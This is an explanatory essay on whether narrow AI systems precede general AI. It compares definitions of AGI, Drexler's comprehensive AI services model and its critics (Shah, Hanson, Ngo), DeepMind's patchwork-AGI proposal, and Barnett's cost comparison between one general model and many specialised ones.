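# Does general AI come after narrow AI? The order of capabilities, the cost of generality, and what both mean for forecasts

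## What do "narrow" and "general" mean, and what is supposed to come first?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow artificial intelligence (AI) as a model or system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, and general-purpose AI as a model or system that can perform a variety of tasks. The chess engine Stockfish is narrow because it only picks chess moves, though it does so better than any human player. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT is general-purpose because it can translate a page, fix a software fault and explain a tax form.

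A task here means a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as a translated page. A specialised (or narrow) system is one built or trained for one task or field. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that performs many different tasks, even if it does some of them badly.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, such a system could do any desk job in an office, from keeping accounts to drafting contracts, and would pick up an unfamiliar job about as fast as a capable new colleague. Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*).

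People set different bars for calling AI "general". OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, so it does not require the trained skill of a surgeon or a tax lawyer. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, question whether even humans are general.

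### Generality by degrees

A yes-or-no label leaves out a lot, so *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a grid. One axis is performance, or depth, which is how well a system does a task compared with people. From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. The other axis is generality, or breadth, which is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level.

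| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator, compiler | people doing piecework online (Amazon Mechanical Turk) |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on short essays and simple code | none |
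| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structure), AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

The placements date from September 2023. A revision two years later renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but added no newer general-purpose models, so the empty cells are not reliable evidence of what models could do in 2026. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects. The same systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Such uneven capabilities are usually called "jagged".

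The phrase "narrow before general" comes from the pattern in the table, where the narrow column reaches superhuman and the general column stops at the first level. Some of this pattern follows from the scoring rule. A general system earns a level only by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so expert performance on one task can't come later than expert performance on most tasks, however engineers build the systems.

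The narrow column also mixes two kinds of system. It includes Deep Blue, which IBM built for chess, and the language models of 2023, judged only on short essays and simple code. ChatGPT therefore appears in both columns. Testing whether *specialised systems* come first requires removing the language models from the narrow column, because their entries show only that a general-purpose model is better at some things than at others.

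The grid's two columns may be too few. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the grid for treating generality as binary. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival families of definition, finds the link between human percentiles and the grid's levels underspecified. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a general system must master, though they expect the share to be very high and probably short of 100%.

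Authors also draw the line between the columns in different places. The grid lists AlphaFold as a superhuman *narrow* system, but Bengio and colleagues class its successor, AlphaFold 3, as *general-purpose* because scientists can adapt models of its kind to many problems about molecules. Anyone compiling a record of which kind of system reached a capability first will have to classify cases like this one, and the classification can change the result.

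### Doing a task and learning one

The grid only partly captures a second distinction, between having a skill and being able to learn new ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) explains why chess was a misleading milestone. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which would have served for other skills as well. We can't infer the same about a program, because its makers can produce almost any level of skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet therefore proposes to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

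Two systems could perform the same tasks today and differ greatly in what they can do next month. Morris and colleagues accept this and include the ability to learn new skills among the requirements for the general column, since no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. They also suspect that a system with this ability would move up the levels faster.

The 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* describes a hypothetical, much better version of OpenAI's o3 that can find and run any software on the internet. It would be superhuman at chess because it would download a chess engine, but it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers trained it again. This system would be very general if we counted the tasks it can do, but it may not be general by Chollet's measure.

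### How developers make a system, and what they pay

A model learns from data through training, in which a program repeatedly shows it examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. For a general-purpose model, the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images, for a particular use. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Inference is running a trained model to get an answer, which takes computing time at every use.

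The costs work much as they do in a bakery. Suppose a baker pays €10,000 for an oven and then €1 in flour and heat for each loaf. The oven is a fixed cost, which she pays once, and the €1 is a marginal cost, which she pays for each additional loaf. Her average cost is €11 a loaf after 1,000 loaves and €1.10 after 100,000. If she also bakes cakes in the same oven, she avoids buying the second oven that a separate cake shop would need. Economists call this kind of saving an economy of scope. But if an oven that does both jobs well costs €25,000, it is cheaper to buy two single-purpose ovens at €10,000 each.

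A developer pays for pre-training once per model but pays for inference each time the model is used. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model for roughly $10,000. That figure excludes pre-training, and fine-tuning could cost so little only because someone had already paid far more to pre-train the model.

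With specialised systems, each new task tends to add a fixed cost. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that using a task-specific model for something else usually means rebuilding it from scratch, whereas fine-tuning modifies a general-purpose model that already works. They add that developers of predictive models seldom adapt an old one, because rebuilding is more straightforward. So the repeated fixed cost may be small, and whether one general system costs less than many specialised ones is an empirical question.

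### Four claims in one phrase

"Narrow before general" can stand for at least four different claims:

1. In a given field, a specialised system reaches expert level before a general-purpose model does.
2. Specialised systems together cover all tasks before any single system does.
3. The abilities of one general-purpose model reach human level at different times.
4. Developers make specialised systems out of general-purpose models, so the general-purpose model comes first.

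To test the claim in a single field, we need to know when a specialised system first met a fixed expert standard and when a general-purpose model met the same standard under the same rules. Chess fits the claim, since Deep Blue is in the 99th-percentile row of the grid, while *AGI is not a milestone* still rated language models by themselves as mediocre players at best in 2025. The models must play by themselves because one that may download a chess engine would meet the expert standard at once. A fair tally across fields would also have to include those for which nobody ever built a specialised system.

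A far stronger claim is that specialised systems will cover *every* cognitive task first. A long list of expert programs would not establish this. The evidence would have to be an inventory of cognitive tasks with a specialised system for each, at a date when no single system could do them all. The engineer Eric Drexler's "AI services" illustrate that state. They are bounded, task-focused systems that together could cover every task. The claim fails if a general system arrives while some tasks still lack a specialised one.

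It also depends on what counts as one system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, though they concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Under their rule, a thousand specialised programs behind a single chat window, with something to pick the right one, could count as one general system. Full coverage and general AI might then arrive at the same time. That would make the claim much less interesting, though I don't think it would refute it.

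The unevenness of a single model is easier to document, by scoring each ability separately against a fixed human standard. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for ten abilities from a leading theory of human cognition, each worth up to 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 points in total and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which is close to what Chollet means by learning. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the totals because, in an average, great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. The results also depend on the human standard. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and a system can outperform that sample in an ability long before it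 outperforms the skilled adults used in the grid.

To test the claim that specialised systems descend from general-purpose models, we can check whether developers trained a system from nothing or fine-tuned or distilled it from a general-purpose model. Deep Blue was not derived from such a model. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Bengio and colleagues describe both as reasoning systems specialised for mathematics, and their glossary defines a reasoning system as a general-purpose one. This claim uses "general" in a weaker sense, since it requires only that a general-purpose model comes first, and general AI may still be far off. Wang and colleagues would still count a fine-tuned general-purpose model as general-purpose, in which case the claim would not apply to any specialised systems.

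Specialised systems can therefore come first in chess while general systems come first in mathematics. Cases like chess don't show that specialised systems will cover all work before general AI exists.

### What the order does to a date

Which trend a forecaster should extrapolate to predict when general AI will arrive depends on the order. If specialised systems cover every task first, a forecaster can count the tasks that have a working system and expect general AI only once nearly all of them do. If specialised systems are mostly built from general-purpose models, the count may jump soon after a better model appears, so a low count before then is weak evidence that general AI is distant.

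Uneven abilities also make it hard to put a date on AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues' total score rose by 30 points between two OpenAI models released about two and a half years apart, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 100 around the start of 2029. Both models scored zero on memory storage, so a straight line through those scores never rises. Two models are too few to establish a trend in either case. Still, a forecaster who extrapolates the total would get 2029, while one who waits for the last missing ability would get no date from the same table. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he expected that people would not agree even on the year.

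Cost affects when general AI arrives because it affects how much money goes into the next system. If cheap specialised programs take over the most profitable tasks early, a company has less to gain from spending hundreds of millions of dollars on something more general, and general AI may come later. But if the cheapest way to get a good specialised program is to fine-tune a general-purpose model, sales of specialised programs help pay for the next general-purpose model, and general AI may come sooner.

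## Why expect specialised systems to come first?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives the fullest argument that specialised systems will cover all cognitive work before any single system does. Researchers who worried about advanced AI at that time mostly pictured an "AGI agent", a single program that pursues goals in the world and improves itself until it can do almost anything. Drexler started from services that companies already offered, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search, and asked where they would lead. He called the endpoint "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS.

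### How services could add up to general AI

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. His standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has returned the translated text. The system may contain a great deal of knowledge, since knowledge of chemistry helps with translating a chemistry textbook, but a developer who optimises it for quality and efficiency leaves it no computing time for anything except translating. So a service performs a narrow task, though it may draw on very broad knowledge.

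Drexler then distinguishes doing a task from learning it. People do both with the same brain, but a translation program doesn't have to contain the software that trained it. Developers can gather experience from every copy of a program, train a better version in one place and send it to all of them. A thousand self-driving cars, for example, collect a thousand hours of driving experience in one hour. The copies also share the fixed cost of training.

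Building a new service is also a task, which involves finding out what the client wants, designing and training a system, testing it, releasing it and improving it when users complain. Drexler expects AI to take over these jobs piece by piece, and his whole forecast depends on this automation of AI research. Once services do most of this work, the collection can meet an unforeseen request by producing a new service. He argues that this already amounts to general intelligence, because an intelligence is general if it can keep developing new capabilities. Chollet's measure is also based on learning new skills, but in Drexler's picture the learning happens during development, and the finished programs needn't learn at all.

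Drexler compares services to tiles that cover a space of tasks, with similar tasks close together. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a task that no service yet performs. A request that falls into a gap goes to a slower system that trains a new model for it or, failing that, to a still slower and broader system that does AI research. To find the right tile, software could represent every task and service as a long list of numbers and look for close matches. Drexler cites an algorithm that the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products, which finds the 100 nearest matches among more than 10 million such lists within milliseconds. But finding the right match is harder than searching quickly, and choosing a system that can draft a sound merger contract is a much harder matching problem than recommending a product.

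### Why the collection would come before a single agent

Companies can reach comprehensive services by extending the development methods they already use, whereas an AGI agent, as Drexler notes, is widely thought to need conceptual breakthroughs. An agent that can do everything must also have all the capabilities that the services have and some way to coordinate them. Combining these in one self-modifying program is an additional requirement, and it doesn't make any of the others unnecessary.

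Drexler's argument from the division of labour is stronger. Organic chemists, financial managers and mechanical engineers learn in parallel because their subjects depend little on one another, and a chemical company would gain little by merging their daily work. Drexler expects the same of machines. He questions what it would mean to train one system on conversation, driving and AI research together, including which inputs it would receive and what would count as success. In 2019 researchers were struggling to transfer learning even between similar video games. But specialised components can serve many systems. For example, children rarely chase balls into the road, so a driving program gets few examples, but a separate model of human behaviour could have learned about ball games from playgrounds.

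Drexler's evidence that specialisation is useful includes a translation network that engineers described in 2017. It had thousands of small subnetworks and a managing component that passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The subnetworks came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them those roles. But they all belonged to one network, which the engineers trained as a whole. A large general-purpose model could divide labour internally in the same way, so we can't infer from this result whether *separate* systems would come first.

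Drexler concludes that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value". He argues that customers want particular tasks done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every competence. When someone wants something new, the service that builds services can supply it. He still thinks someone will probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to, and he grants that advanced services would make it easier.

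It is much less clear how long the collection would exist without an agent. Once good planning services exist, somebody could perhaps create an agent almost at once by connecting one to a program that carries out plans and giving the pair internet access. Wei Dai raised this objection soon after the report appeared, in a discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah replied that Drexler probably wouldn't call such a combination an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained it as a whole to pursue a long-term goal. That distinction matters for safety, but it makes little difference to a forecaster who already counts such a collection as general AI.

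### Available sooner, overtaken later

Shah accepts Drexler's order for a different reason. Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) quotes him as saying that structured approaches "tend to be available sooner and to work with less compute". In a structured approach, engineers divide a problem into parts and build a component for each. A speech system might have one component that picks out sounds and another that turns sounds into words. Because the engineers build in some of what they know about the problem, the machine has less to learn from examples.

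The alternative is end-to-end training, in which one network learns to get from the input to the final output. Shah observed that this was already the dominant method in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be becoming so in robotics. He therefore expected a single system to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

Shah restated the point more carefully two years later. For each task there is some amount of data, computing power and model size above which the single system does better than the structured one, and that amount rises with the difficulty of the task. As all three grow, single systems take over the easier tasks while engineers use structured systems to do harder ones for the first time. He expected this to continue up to human-level AI and a little beyond.

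If he is right, specialised systems could be first at every difficult task with a single general system close behind. By the time engineers assembled a structured system for the last remaining kind of office work, single systems would already have taken over most of the other kinds. A forecaster who counted only the specialised successes would overestimate how far away general AI is.

Drexler disputed the expectation that single systems would win. He wrote to Shah that different skills have few direct links, so training them together should bring little benefit, just as knowing ancient Greek does little for celestial mechanics or organic synthesis. Shah suspected that the links look sparse only because human minds are limited, but admitted he didn't know how to argue for this. Neither had direct evidence. Researchers can test whether joint training helps by training models on several tasks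 together and measuring whether performance on each improves.

### Hanson's small steps and specific tools

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of technology. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with an occasional large one. He gives the example of the best locomotives since about 1800, where the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Even a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works. He accepts that AlphaGo was a large advance, but thinks its size was in line with the large advances computing had produced over the previous 70 years.

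Hanson also points to the distribution of citations, in which the most-cited papers collect a relatively small fraction of the total. This is weaker evidence. He says the distribution looks the same in every field, including mathematics, so it may reflect how academics cite more than how knowledge grows.

Hanson told AI Impacts that in schools, jobs and companies, most of the value lies in specific tools and relatively little in the most general ones. He thinks intelligence similarly consists of many tools, none of them fully general. Improving one tool can therefore add only a little to the whole, which would also explain why progress comes in small steps. On this view, developers will have many useful tools long before they have enough for general AI, which Hanson estimated was at least a century away.

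Hanson doubts the obvious objection, that intelligence has a simple core nobody has found yet. He says human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that people pulled ahead because modest improvements in watching, imitating and speaking let them accumulate knowledge across generations. But this example also counts against him, because on his account a few modest changes carried humans past a threshold, with enormous consequences. Small changes in how developers build AI could likewise produce a large change in what it can do.

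Hanson distinguishes the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks, which is Drexler's subject. Innovation is lumpy if progress comes in a few large steps. Tasks are lumpy if one system has to do many of them together because splitting them up would waste too much. A single breakthrough in training could make it easy to build thousands of separate programs. Innovation would then be lumpy, but tasks would not. Or one general-purpose model could improve a little with each version and gradually take on more of the work, in which case innovation would be smooth. Hanson's locomotive example is therefore evidence of gradual progress, but it doesn't show that specialised systems come first.

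For the tasks themselves, Hanson turns to the size of firms. Most scholars today don't share Marx and Engels's expectation that each unregulated industry would end up with a monopolist. Economists study firm size as a choice to "make or buy". A carmaker, for example, can build its own seats or buy them from a supplier. Building them tends to be better if the seats need close coordination with the firm's central decisions, or if a workable contract with a supplier is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

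Hanson thinks Drexler's critics ignore this history. He writes that even the best learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much larger scope will need more. The structure may well be necessary, but one company can train a highly structured model as a single system. The comparison with firms is also imperfect, because a firm that takes on a second line of business has to hire and supervise more people, whereas a model that has learned to summarise contracts may need only a new instruction to summarise medical records. Hanson's rule is still useful because it draws attention to how closely the parts of a task depend on each other.

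### Where the services may not come apart

Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019). He objects to the parts of Drexler's argument that depend on work being cleanly divisible.

Ngo argues that many complex tasks don't split into separable parts. His example is the post he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another service to write the post. He doesn't object to modules themselves, but he expects systems to be uncompetitive if people must specify, or even understand, their modules and connections, because learned arrangements were already outperforming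 designed ones on simpler tasks.

The division of labour also seems less useful if the same abilities are needed everywhere. People use mostly the same faculties for most of what they do. A legal service and a medical service both have to read documents, weigh evidence and explain a conclusion. Ngo thinks it would probably be more efficient to put shared faculties into one system, especially if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining. Drexler's service for building services would then be needed much less often, since an existing system could handle most requests.

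Drexler treats coordinating services as one more service. Ngo replies that whatever combines modules for an unfamiliar task needs a broad understanding of the world, and may need to supervise a complicated plan for a very long time. If such a coordinator exists, one system has much of the generality that Drexler spread over many programs. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too. Whether that works again depends on whether the task can be split.

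Ngo is still broadly sympathetic to the claim that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI exists. Deep learning systems might continue to succeed wherever data is plentiful, even if they don't learn to reason in general ways. A system trained on court documents could imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases without understanding law as they do.

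He concedes less than he may seem to. By a superhuman AGI he means one system that does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as or better than *any* human, whereas replacing most lawyers requires only ordinary professional competence. So some of the gap between the two events comes from the higher bar for AGI, and would exist even if one general-purpose model reached both milestones.

### Writing a research essay

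In Ngo's example, a client wants a long essay on why bus travel in a city declined. One service searches for documents, another summarises them, a third calculates passenger numbers, a fourth writes the text and a fifth checks the references. Searching, calculating and checking references are easy to separate from the rest, because the next program can use their results without any information about how they were produced.

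Now suppose the draft's thesis is that higher fares were to blame, but a table in one old report shows that the city cancelled most evening buses a year before fares rose. The essay needs a different thesis and another search. The existing summaries are of little use, because the summarising service wrote them when the question was about fares and left out the timetables. The writing service can either carry on with poor summaries or read the documents itself, in which case it needs everything the summarising service had.

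Reading and writing belong together here under Hanson's rule, because each keeps changing what the other has to do. Drexler could answer that a writing service with broad knowledge is still a service, as a translator with broad knowledge is, and he would be right by his own definition. But the essay would then depend on a broad system that can read almost anything, reason about it and revise its view, with a few narrow tools around it. The search engine and the statistics program would come first, and the complete essay would have to wait for the broad system.

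Many tasks are easier to divide than this. A company that processes invoices can separate reading the amount, checking it against an order and making the payment, because each step has a fixed result. So Drexler's argument is strong for work with settled procedures, but much weaker for work where most of the time is spent finding out what the question is.

### Drexler after language models

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, when GPT-4 was available. He thought the services model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. In 2019 he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but by 2023 one general technology was translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions.

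He kept the idea of specialised services but now said that developers create them by adapting a general model to a role, through fine-tuning or through instructions that set the context. This can make the model better at the job, cheaper to run and more reliable. "Generality facilitates specialization", he wrote. Most readers of the report in 2019 would have concluded the opposite, that specialised systems come first.

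Drexler also gave up part of his argument from complexity, which claimed that a single system is harder to build than a collection. He judged that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken this claim because they suggest how one system can contain a broad range of functions. It might be possible to build general agents more directly than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer than services, and he expected the leading general applications to use several models.

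The services model holds up in the review partly because it is so flexible. Drexler defined services by what they do and left open how developers implement them, so one model that translates and writes code provides two services. By that standard almost any useful AI product fits the services model, so the success of language models is not strong evidence for it. The original report also contained a firmer expectation, that a broad system would draw on distinct components, each trained in its own subject. By 2026, general-purpose models handled translation, programming and questions about images without a separately built model for each. This is evidence against that expectation, at least for work with text and pictures.

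### General AI as a patchwork

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since proposed a version that doesn't depend on narrow components. Their paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. They argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. An agent here is an AI model with the means to act, such as a search tool or the ability to run code. Agents with different skills would pass tasks to one another, which would make the group as a whole general.

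Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results into a summary. They write that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent can.

The division works because filings, figures and charts are easy to hand over. Dividing the bus essay this way would be much harder. Agent A also has the broadest part, since it has to decide what the report needs and what the results mean. It's unclear from the example whether agent A could do the whole job if it also had the search tool and the code. If it could, the company would have a general-purpose model with several tools, and the other agents would be convenient but not necessary.

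The economic case is that a leading model is too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that even if leading models became much cheaper, custom specialised ones might still cost slightly less. Software that routes each task to a suitable agent would then matter more than any one model. This reasoning covers the cost of running a system but leaves out the cost of building all those specialists, which is the basis of Matthew Barnett's objection to Drexler's model.

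A low price is also weak evidence of which system did a task *first*. An expensive general model may be the first to draft an acceptable contract, and a cheap contract program may follow a year later, perhaps trained on data from the general model. Someone who looked at the market after that would see many specialised systems alongside the general model and might wrongly conclude that the specialised ones came first.

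How soon a patchwork forms depends on how easily agents can work together. Tomašev and colleagues point to shared communication standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which let agents find and use each other's skills and tools. If agents remain hard to connect, the network stays sparse and general capability comes later. If connecting them becomes almost effortless, companies may adopt agents very quickly. General capability could emerge gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better program for assigning tasks. A sudden change would be a lump in Hanson's sense even if each agent had improved slowly.

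The members of a patchwork don't have to be narrow. They may even be copies of one base model with different tools and instructions. So the hypothesis is compatible with general-purpose models arriving before most specialised agents, as long as a single fully general system comes later.

It also assumes that single agents remain patchy for long enough. In support, Tomašev and colleagues cite measurements of software tasks in which most models had a time horizon of under three hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But by May 2026 METR, which made these measurements, had put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A model that can handle long software tasks may still have serious gaps in other kinds of work, but the more a single agent can finish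 by itself, the less often it needs a group.

### What would count as confirmation

Tomašev and colleagues come closest to stating a test for a patchwork AGI, which would exist if a network of agents routinely solved tasks that none of its members could solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general. They propose to track the hardest tasks that groups can complete, how often new collaborations produce new capabilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form. A fair test would also give the best single agent the same tools and computing power, since a group might otherwise do better only because it had a calculator or ran for longer. In a weaker sense of the term, they also accept human specialists as members, provided that the agents set the objectives and people do only narrow jobs or physical work. Including people would make it easier to claim that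 a patchwork AGI exists, but harder to say when it first appeared.

Hanson told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates. He also wanted someone to track the automation of American jobs over time. His view would fit steady automation, occupation by occupation, but not one new method that suddenly made AI useful in dozens of unrelated occupations.

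Drexler, Shah and Ngo have set no comparable tests, but their arguments imply some. Drexler's expectations from 2023 would hold up if the most versatile products still interpreted a request and then coordinated several distinct models, but not if one model did broad work better on its own. If Shah is right, an assembled system will be the first to do a hard task in each field, and a single model will overtake it as computing and data grow. Fields where a general-purpose model succeeded before any assembled system did would be evidence against his account.

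If Ngo's objections are right, unified systems will beat specialised ones first at work like the research essay, where work on one part keeps changing the others, and later at work like invoice processing. His concession is a separate claim about jobs, and it would prove correct if AI replaced people in most cognitively difficult occupations while every existing system was still clearly worse than the best humans at many tasks. Either many specialised programs or one mediocre general system could bring that about, so anyone citing it as evidence for specialised systems would also have to find out which kind replaced the workers.

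## Is it cheaper to build one general system or many specialised ones?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, argued that automation as he understood it from Drexler's report would cost too much. On his reading, which he granted might not be what Drexler meant, developers train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, starting with the cheapest, and automation spreads gradually from task to task. Training from scratch made some sense in 2018, when training budgets were tiny. It is very wasteful if each task needs a model trained with 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), because a developer could train one general-purpose model and adapt it to all of them.

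His objection concerns fixed costs only. A specialised system may still be cheaper each time somebody uses it, which is a separate question.

### The break-even point

Suppose we want to automate N tasks. If a specialised system costs s to build, N of them cost N × s. A general system costs G once, plus a for adapting it to each task, so the total is G + N × a. The general system is cheaper when

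N > G / (s − a)

A general system costs G to build and saves s − a on each task, where s is the cost of building a specialised system and a is the cost of adapting the general one. It is cheaper overall only if these savings add up to more than G. If a is as high as s, there are no savings, and the general system costs more however many tasks it is used for.

In Barnett's hypothetical example, each specialised system costs $1 trillion (s), a general system costs $999 billion (G), and each task the general system handles adds $1 billion (a). For one task, either approach costs $1 trillion. For ten tasks, the specialised systems cost $10 trillion and the general system costs $1.009 trillion in total.

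With these numbers, the general system is cheaper from the start, because a system that can learn any task costs slightly less than one that can only translate. If a specialised system instead cost $10 billion, the two routes would break even at 999 / (10 − 1) = 111 tasks, where each route would cost $1.11 trillion in total. For fewer tasks, specialised systems would be cheaper.

The next table shows how many tasks each route has automated after a given amount of spending.

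| Total spending | Specialised, at $1 trillion each | Specialised, at $10 billion each | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| $1 trillion | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| $1.11 trillion | 1 | 111 | 111 |
| $2 trillion | 2 | 200 | 1,001 |

If the industry spends $1 trillion a year, it can build specialised systems at a steady rate of one or 100 a year, depending on their price. With the general approach, it automates one task in the first year and 1,000 in the second. Barnett called this one big "lump" of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

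The table also shows that the cheaper route needn't come first. If specialised systems cost $10 billion each, they cover 100 tasks before the general system does its second task, even though the general system is much cheaper for an economy with thousands of tasks. Specialised systems never get ahead if they cost $1 trillion each.

The value of the tasks also matters. If automating a task is worth $5 billion, nobody will pay $10 billion for a specialised system to do it. A general system would earn $4 billion on each such task after adaptation costs, and would recover the $999 billion spent building it after 250 tasks. It could therefore be the first system to do many tasks for which a specialised one was never worth building.

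### Why general-purpose models fit the formula

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a cost structure for today's general-purpose models that closely resembles G + N × a. G is the cost of pre-training, and a is the cost of fine-tuning for each area of application. Fine-tuning costs much less, and a company adapting a model to its own business usually has relevant data already, such as a hospital group's records of past treatments. Korinek and Vipra expect very large economies of scope, since the same model can copyedit a text, plan a holiday, find errors in code and give health advice.

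Developers could in principle widen a specialised system until it became general, but Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) explain in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* why this is much harder than narrowing a general one. When engineers train a specialised model on data from unrelated fields, it often loses abilities it had before (catastrophic forgetting), so they usually have to rebuild the system from a more general one. To narrow a general model, they can fine-tune it or connect it to a collection of documents that it searches before answering.

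Fine-tuning can make a general model forget things too, but a company that adapts one to tax law doesn't mind if it gets worse at writing poems. A company that wants its tax program to learn medicine still needs it to know tax. So an industry that had built 50 specialised systems would still have to pay nearly all of G to build a general one.

The financial company Bloomberg trained a specialised language model, BloombergGPT, mainly on its own archive of financial news, filings and prices. According to Hasan and colleagues, it did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on financial tasks and worse on others. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with more computing power and more varied data, then outperformed BloombergGPT on specialised financial tasks as well. This is only one case, and it compares models of different generations and sizes, but it shows that a company may pay s and soon find that a general model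 does the job better, a risk the formula leaves out.

The comparison between N × s and G + N × a also changes once somebody has paid G. A law firm that wants an AI assistant then compares s with the sum of a and whatever the developer charges for using the general model. Meta let most companies download and modify its Llama models free of charge, so a firm that uses one of them compares s with a alone.

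Specialised systems can still be the cheaper option where each one costs very little to build. Banks use small statistical models to predict which borrowers will default or which payments are fraudulent. Developers usually build such models from scratch, as Wang and colleagues observed, so s may be lower than a.

### What G and a come to in practice

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Spending on compute for the most advanced systems had grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year. At that rate, $130 million in 2023 becomes about $1.2 billion in 2025 and $3.8 billion in 2026. Korinek and Vipra wrote that simple extrapolation might lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, but the same growth rate from this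 starting point gives only about $350 billion in 2030.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it published that October before selling shares to the public. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier.

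This is far more than the cost of training one model because it covers work on several models, including failed experiments. It may still be closer to what Barnett meant by G, because developers have to find out what to train before they can do the final training run. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending on this work at a rate of about $12 billion a year, excluding its researchers' pay.

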